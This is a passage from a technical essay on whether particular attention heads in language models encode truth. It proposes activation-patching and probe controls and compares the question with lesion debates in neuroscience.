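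By this standard, even the faithful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state, and patching the whole MLP state has no effect that would support the MLP direction. Attention heads are less prone to the MLP's specific problem. GPT-2's MLP layers reduce 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along many directions are lost, whereas a LLaMA head expands 128 numbers to 4,096. Much of a head's output can still have no effect on later layers, so researchers should patch heads' whole states first and use trained directions only to refine the result.

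### A transfer test for candidate truth heads

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this kind for truth heads. Such a test would use statements that the model classifies correctly and heads chosen on separate data. Researchers would copy the heads' entire outputs at the full stop that ends each statement, where Marks and Tegmark found activations that influence the model's true-or-false answer.

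Take a true target $t$, such as "The city of Rome is in Italy", and two sources on another subject, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and the same sentence with "goat". Let $M(t \leftarrow s)$ be the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" after a patch from source $s$. The effect of the source's truth value is the average of

$$E = M(t \leftarrow s_{\text{true}}) - M(t \leftarrow s_{\text{false}})$$

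Both patches bring in a foreign subject and disturb the model, so these influences largely cancel out. If the heads carry truth, $E$ should be positive for true and false targets alike. The test needs the following controls:

1. Patch in the target's own state. The verdict should not change.
2. Use negated sources as well as plain ones. The effect should follow truth even where truth and likelihood point in opposite directions.
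3. Replace "TRUE" and "FALSE" with letters and swap their meanings. The effect should follow the meaning and not the letter.
4. Add an instruction to lie to the source, the target or both. The answers should match the row for truth in the table of predictions above.
5. Patch many random sets of heads from the same layers, with changes of the same size. The candidates should have a clearly larger effect.
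6. Patch the whole residual stream at the same token. If this does not move the verdict either, the test cannot detect a truth signal there, and a failure by the heads means nothing.

At least one context should involve no verdict. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests one, because its models used the truth of one statement to help predict the next. After "The city of Rome is in Italy. The capital of Spain is", patching in a state that encodes "false" should make "Madrid" less likely. There is no obvious reason why a signal that only prepares the model to output "FALSE" would have this effect.

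Researchers should patch sets of heads as well as single heads. When Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2, patching any single head in the key layer failed to switch an answer. Patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time, while patching the layer's full attention output worked about 48% of the time. A single candidate truth head might likewise fail because it carries only part of the signal. But if patching the residual stream reliably reverses the verdict, and patching even large sets of candidate heads does no better than patching random ones, the truth signal at that token probably comes from somewhere else.

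## Deciding whether the head is the right unit

A model's truth signal might come from a few heads, a whole layer, certain token positions, or the sum of many small contributions. Neuroscientists similarly disputed whether the cortex divides into parts with separate functions.

### When the amount of damage matters more than the place

Lashley concluded from his maze experiments that how much cortex a rat lost mattered more than which part it lost, a principle he called mass action. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of an area can do the work of the whole.

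The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that rats find their way through a maze with several senses, each of which could have its own area of the cortex. Larger lesions would damage more of these areas and so impair performance more, even if every sense were localized. Lashley later removed the visual cortex of rats that were already blind, and they still lost their memory of the maze. The visual cortex must therefore have contributed something besides sight, but this doesn't prove that all parts of the cortex are interchangeable.

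Hunter's objection also applies to broad tests of truth. A model might have ten groups of heads, each necessary for judging statements about a different subject. If removing any one group lowered accuracy on its subject from 95% to 50%, the average over all ten subjects would fall by 4.5 percentage points. Removing any two would lower it by 9 points. The average alone would suggest mass action, but separate scores would show that removing each group affects only one subject.

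### Do the undamaged parts work as before?

Inferences from brain lesions usually assume that the undamaged parts of the brain still work as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. One of her examples is patients who lose knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of artifacts. Someone who makes the locality assumption would naturally conclude that the brain has a separate store for knowledge of living things.

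Farah and James McClelland had modelled an alternative in 1991. Their network stored what things look like in one group of units and what they do or are used for in another. No units were reserved for living things, but knowledge of living things depended more on the visual units, so damaging those units impaired it. The network also lost knowledge of what living things do, because the undamaged units that stored it no longer got enough support from the visual ones.

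Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, held that parallel distributed processing networks count against the idea that the mind consists of strictly separate modules, not against the locality assumption. Another reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), argued that researchers can reject the locality assumption without accepting that representations are distributed.

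The locality assumption holds only partly for transformers. After an ablation, every remaining head still applies the same rule to its inputs, but downstream breakage and self-repair change what later heads produce.

### Localized, redundant and distributed functions

A function is localized if one head performs it, redundant if several heads could each perform it alone, and distributed if many heads each contribute a part that is not enough by itself. These possibilities predict different results:

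| Truth information is | Removing one head | Removing many heads together | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | Large loss for one head, none for the others | Large loss if the set includes that head | One head succeeds and the rest are near chance |
| Redundant | Little or no loss | Sudden loss when the last copy goes | Many heads succeed and make similar mistakes |
| Distributed | Small loss for many heads | Loss grows with the number removed | Single heads do poorly, but a joint probe succeeds |

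The predictions about removal are less reliable in practice because self-repair can make a localized function look redundant. The predictions about probes assume that a linear probe can read the information.

We can make the difference between redundant and distributed information more precise. Suppose each head's probe score separates true from false statements by $d$ standard deviations, and the errors of any two heads have a correlation of $r$. The average score of $k$ heads then separates them by

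$$d_k = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

If $d$ is 0.5 and the scores are normally distributed, one head has an AUROC of about 0.64. Averaging 32 such heads raises it to 0.98 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.67 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because the heads then mostly make the same errors.

A head that responds very selectively may still be part of a distributed representation. Plaut and McClelland made this point in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* about neurons that respond strongly to one familiar object. Mixed cases are also possible. In *Response to Susilo and Duchaine*, Plaut and Behrmann propose that a distributed network of partially specialized areas handles faces and words, and that the degree of specialization varies from person to person.

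### When a random head does almost as well

The experiments in *HalluTracer* suggest that truth information is highly redundant, at least for probes. They gave language models statements from three labeled sets and trained a probe on every head, using its output at the last token of the prompt. They then chose heads in each layer by different rules and averaged the probes' probabilities over all layers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROCs were:

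| Heads used in each layer | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 0.808 | 0.954 | 0.883 |
| Best five heads, averaged | 0.809 | 0.954 | 0.884 |
| One random head | 0.804 | 0.947 | 0.880 |
| Worst head | 0.787 | 0.917 | 0.870 |

Each row combines heads from all 32 layers, so the table doesn't show that a single random head can perform this well. In a separate comparison on five models, replacing the selected heads with the whole residual stream changed AUROC by at most 0.005 on the first two sets and raised it by about 0.02 on HELM.

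Heads in the same layer also gave similar scores to the same statements. In the three models tested for this, the average correlation between two heads' probabilities on HaluEval2 was between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes all learned the same labels, but that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 at most, because even the best heads separated true from false statements by only about 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations. The heads must therefore share many of their errors too. The Llama 2 heads scored 5.7 on a measure that would be 32 if they were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

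Combining layers helped more than combining heads. Averaging over all layers beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.5 to 5.2 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. The separation grew by 3% to 27%. It would have grown more than fivefold if 32 equally good layers had made independent errors, so the layers were also largely redundant.

These results weaken the case for singling out a few heads as truthful based on their probes' accuracy, but they don't show that every head computes truth. Each head reads the residual stream, so once an earlier component has written a strong signal there, many later heads may pass on part of it. A useful control would be to train a probe on the residual stream after a random matrix has compressed it to 128 numbers. If that probe did as well as the probe on a head, the head's accuracy would not be evidence of specialization.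 *HalluTracer* didn't test the effect of removing heads, so the redundancy it found may not extend to the information the model uses.

In a further test on TruthfulQA, the probes predicted whether the model's answer would contain an error before the model had written anything. They had no answer to assess, so their scores in this test must reflect something other than the truth of a statement, such as how difficult or misleading the question was.

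### Signals from the question and from the answer

Truth information may also depend on which tokens the model can consult. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and a probe on the residual stream predicted whether each answer was correct. Luo and colleagues then blocked attention to the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina". If the probe read layer $k$, they set

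$$A_l(i, j) = 0 \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, k$$

where $A_l(i,j)$ is the attention weight from a later token $i$ to a key question token $j$. Later tokens could no longer collect information directly from those words.

Luo and colleagues called an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. They report that the probe's probability shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Part of this contrast follows from the sorting, because only answers with a large enough change counted as question-anchored. However, many answer-anchored answers could still have shown moderate changes, and apparently few did.

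Other tests support the distinction between question-anchored and answer-anchored answers. Before Luo and colleagues sorted the answers, a measure of how much the probe depended on attention to the question already had two peaks, one near zero. When they replaced the question's key words with those of another question, the probe's classification flipped much more often for question-anchored answers. When they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the classification hardly changed for answer-anchored answers. Separate probes for the two groups, weighted by a prediction of each answer's group, also detected errors better than a single probe. On one set of questions, this approach raised the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.887 to 0.921, while weighting the two probes randomly lowered it to 0.755.

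An answer-anchored signal ignores the question, so it can't encode whether the answer is correct, even if it predicts correctness well. For example, "Columbia" is correct if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina but wrong if it asks for the capital of Georgia. A probe that ignores the question may be using the answer's wording or the familiarity of the names in it. Longer answers are less clear, since they may repeat part of the question or contain other claims that the model can evaluate.

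Question-anchored answers were more accurate and tended to concern better-known subjects. Researchers who test candidate truth heads only on famous cities may therefore find heads that compare the answer with the question, and a probe for obscure facts may rely on something else. Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens, so they must carry the question's contribution. But Luo and colleagues blocked it in every head at once, so their results don't show whether a few heads or hundreds normally carry it. Blocking the same words for one set of heads at a time would help answer this.

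### A head that helps to produce truth information without showing it

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* includes a network small enough to trace how a truth signal arises, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. In sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", both capitals are correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise random. If the network has memorized the correct capitals and the number of possible capitals is very large, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces its average loss on the last word by

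$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even in the latter case, training produced a linear separation of true from false sequences. The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500.

In a simplified version that the paper analyses mathematically, the head gives equal weight to the country $x$ and the capital $y$ and adds up their contributions:

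$$\zeta(x,y) = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $g(x)$ is the correct capital of country $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the country whose capital is $y$. The vectors $e$ stand for countries, the vectors $u$ stand for capitals, and all of them are at right angles. For "France, Paris", the two France terms have opposite signs, as do the two Paris terms, so each pair partly cancels, while for "France, Rome" nothing cancels. If all four coefficients are 1, the result has length 0 for a true pair and 2 for a false one.

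A linear probe on this output can't tell true pairs from false ones, for the same reason it can't combine separate signals for match and negation. The output is the sum of one part for the country and one for the capital, so the outputs for the two true pairs, "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome", add up to the same total as those for the two false pairs, "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris".

The separation appears when the network rescales the residual stream by its length. A true pair leaves the stream shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. A linear probe can detect this amplification in any part of the stream that would otherwise be constant, such as the signal for a token's position. The rescaling also makes the network more confident about the last word when the first pair is true. In a version of the network that learned its own word vectors and attention weights, linear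 probes applied before the rescaling likewise did no better than always guessing the more common label, while those applied after it succeeded.

If larger models worked this way, ranking heads by probe accuracy would miss the head that makes the comparison. Probes on heads in later layers, which read the rescaled stream, could be very accurate just because those heads copy the result. Removing the original head would destroy the signal, but the head and the rescaling step would produce that signal together.

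Real models may work differently. Their attention weights can depend on whether two words belong together, so a single head could produce a linearly separable output by itself. The paper presents its mechanism as a proof of concept and probably not the only one. It also reports some related behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction in layer 11 raised that probability again.

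The evidence that false statements cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false, so the figures are little evidence of whether untrue claims occur together.

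### Heads that keep their scores after further training

The best evidence that heads are stable units comes from models that share an ancestor. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared language models with versions that developers had trained further, often to read images as well as text. They gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either right or made up. The accuracy of a probe on a head's output at the end of the answer became that head's truth score. They then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in two models:

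| Comparison | Data used for the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and their image-reading descendants | Same or matched | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna and its image-reading descendants | Different | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna and Mistral, an unrelated model | Different | 0.04 to 0.08 |

A head's score persists through much further training and partly carries over to a different dataset. This favours studying heads, because a researcher who has characterized a head in one model can expect to find a similar one in models trained further from it.

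But inheritance doesn't show that the heads track truth. The further training hardly changed the attention weights. By the measure Choi and colleagues used, Vicuna differed from Mistral by about 1.01 but from its own descendants by only about 0.03. Scores for almost any property, including sentence length, would probably correlate strongly between models with such similar weights. Repeating the comparison with probes for length or topic would test whether truth scores are unusually stable.

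The near-zero correlation with Mistral is also hard to interpret, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to correspond to head 5 in a separately trained model, so both models could have truth heads with different numbers. Choi and colleagues rotated one model's probe weights to match the other's, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, but they still paired the heads by number. A better comparison would pair heads by how they behave on other text before comparing their truth scores.

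Choi and colleagues also amplified heads according to their scores, but the best-known gains are less impressive than they look. Amplifying Vicuna's heads using scores from the Llama 2 model it was trained from raised its accuracy at recognizing made-up answers from 38.9% to 48.5%, which is about what guessing would give. On yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, amplification raised one model's accuracy from 87.7% to 88.3%, while random changes to the heads lowered it to 87.1%. But the random changes multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 2, while amplification used a much narrower range, from 1 to about 1.3. Shuffling the real multipliers among the heads would have been a fairer control.

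### Truth or relevance to the question

Choi and colleagues mapped where the high-scoring heads attend in pictures to see what those heads do. They asked an image-reading model questions such as "Who is wearing the dress?" and compared the heads' attention with their attention when the model was asked to describe the picture in general. The three heads with the highest truth scores focused on the people or objects the question asked about. The three with the lowest scores produced diagonal or striped patterns that hardly changed between questions.

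This looks more like a search for relevant evidence than a judgement of truth, because the model had not yet received an answer to judge. The comparison is also small, and layer depth may explain part of the difference, since the low-scoring heads were mostly in the earliest layers.

The labels suggest that a high score means a head's output reflects agreement with the supplied evidence, even if that evidence is false. In one dataset, a text misdescribes a picture, so the right answer to a question is "yes" according to the text but "no" according to the picture. Choi and colleagues used the text as the standard for language models and the picture for models that read images. On HaluEval, another of their datasets, answer length could also explain a high score.

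Scores from HaluEval helped little with truths about the world. A Llama 2 chat model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA was 56.4%. When Choi and colleagues used the HaluEval scores to amplify heads in the model, its truthfulness was 56.9% with scores from the base model and 55.4% with the chat model's own scores.

To separate truth from relevance, researchers could vary them independently. For example, they could give a model the true context "Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine" and the question "Which river runs through Paris?", followed by one of four answers:

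| | Relevant to the question | Not relevant to the question |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Paris lies on the Seine" | "Paris is the capital of France" |
| False | "Paris lies on the Danube" | "Paris is the capital of Spain" |

A head that follows truth should separate the top row from the bottom row, and a head that follows relevance should separate the left column from the right. Adding contexts that contain false statements would help show whether a head follows truth or agreement with the context. A head that only finds relevant evidence could still be essential for truthful answers, because another component would need that evidence to check the statement.
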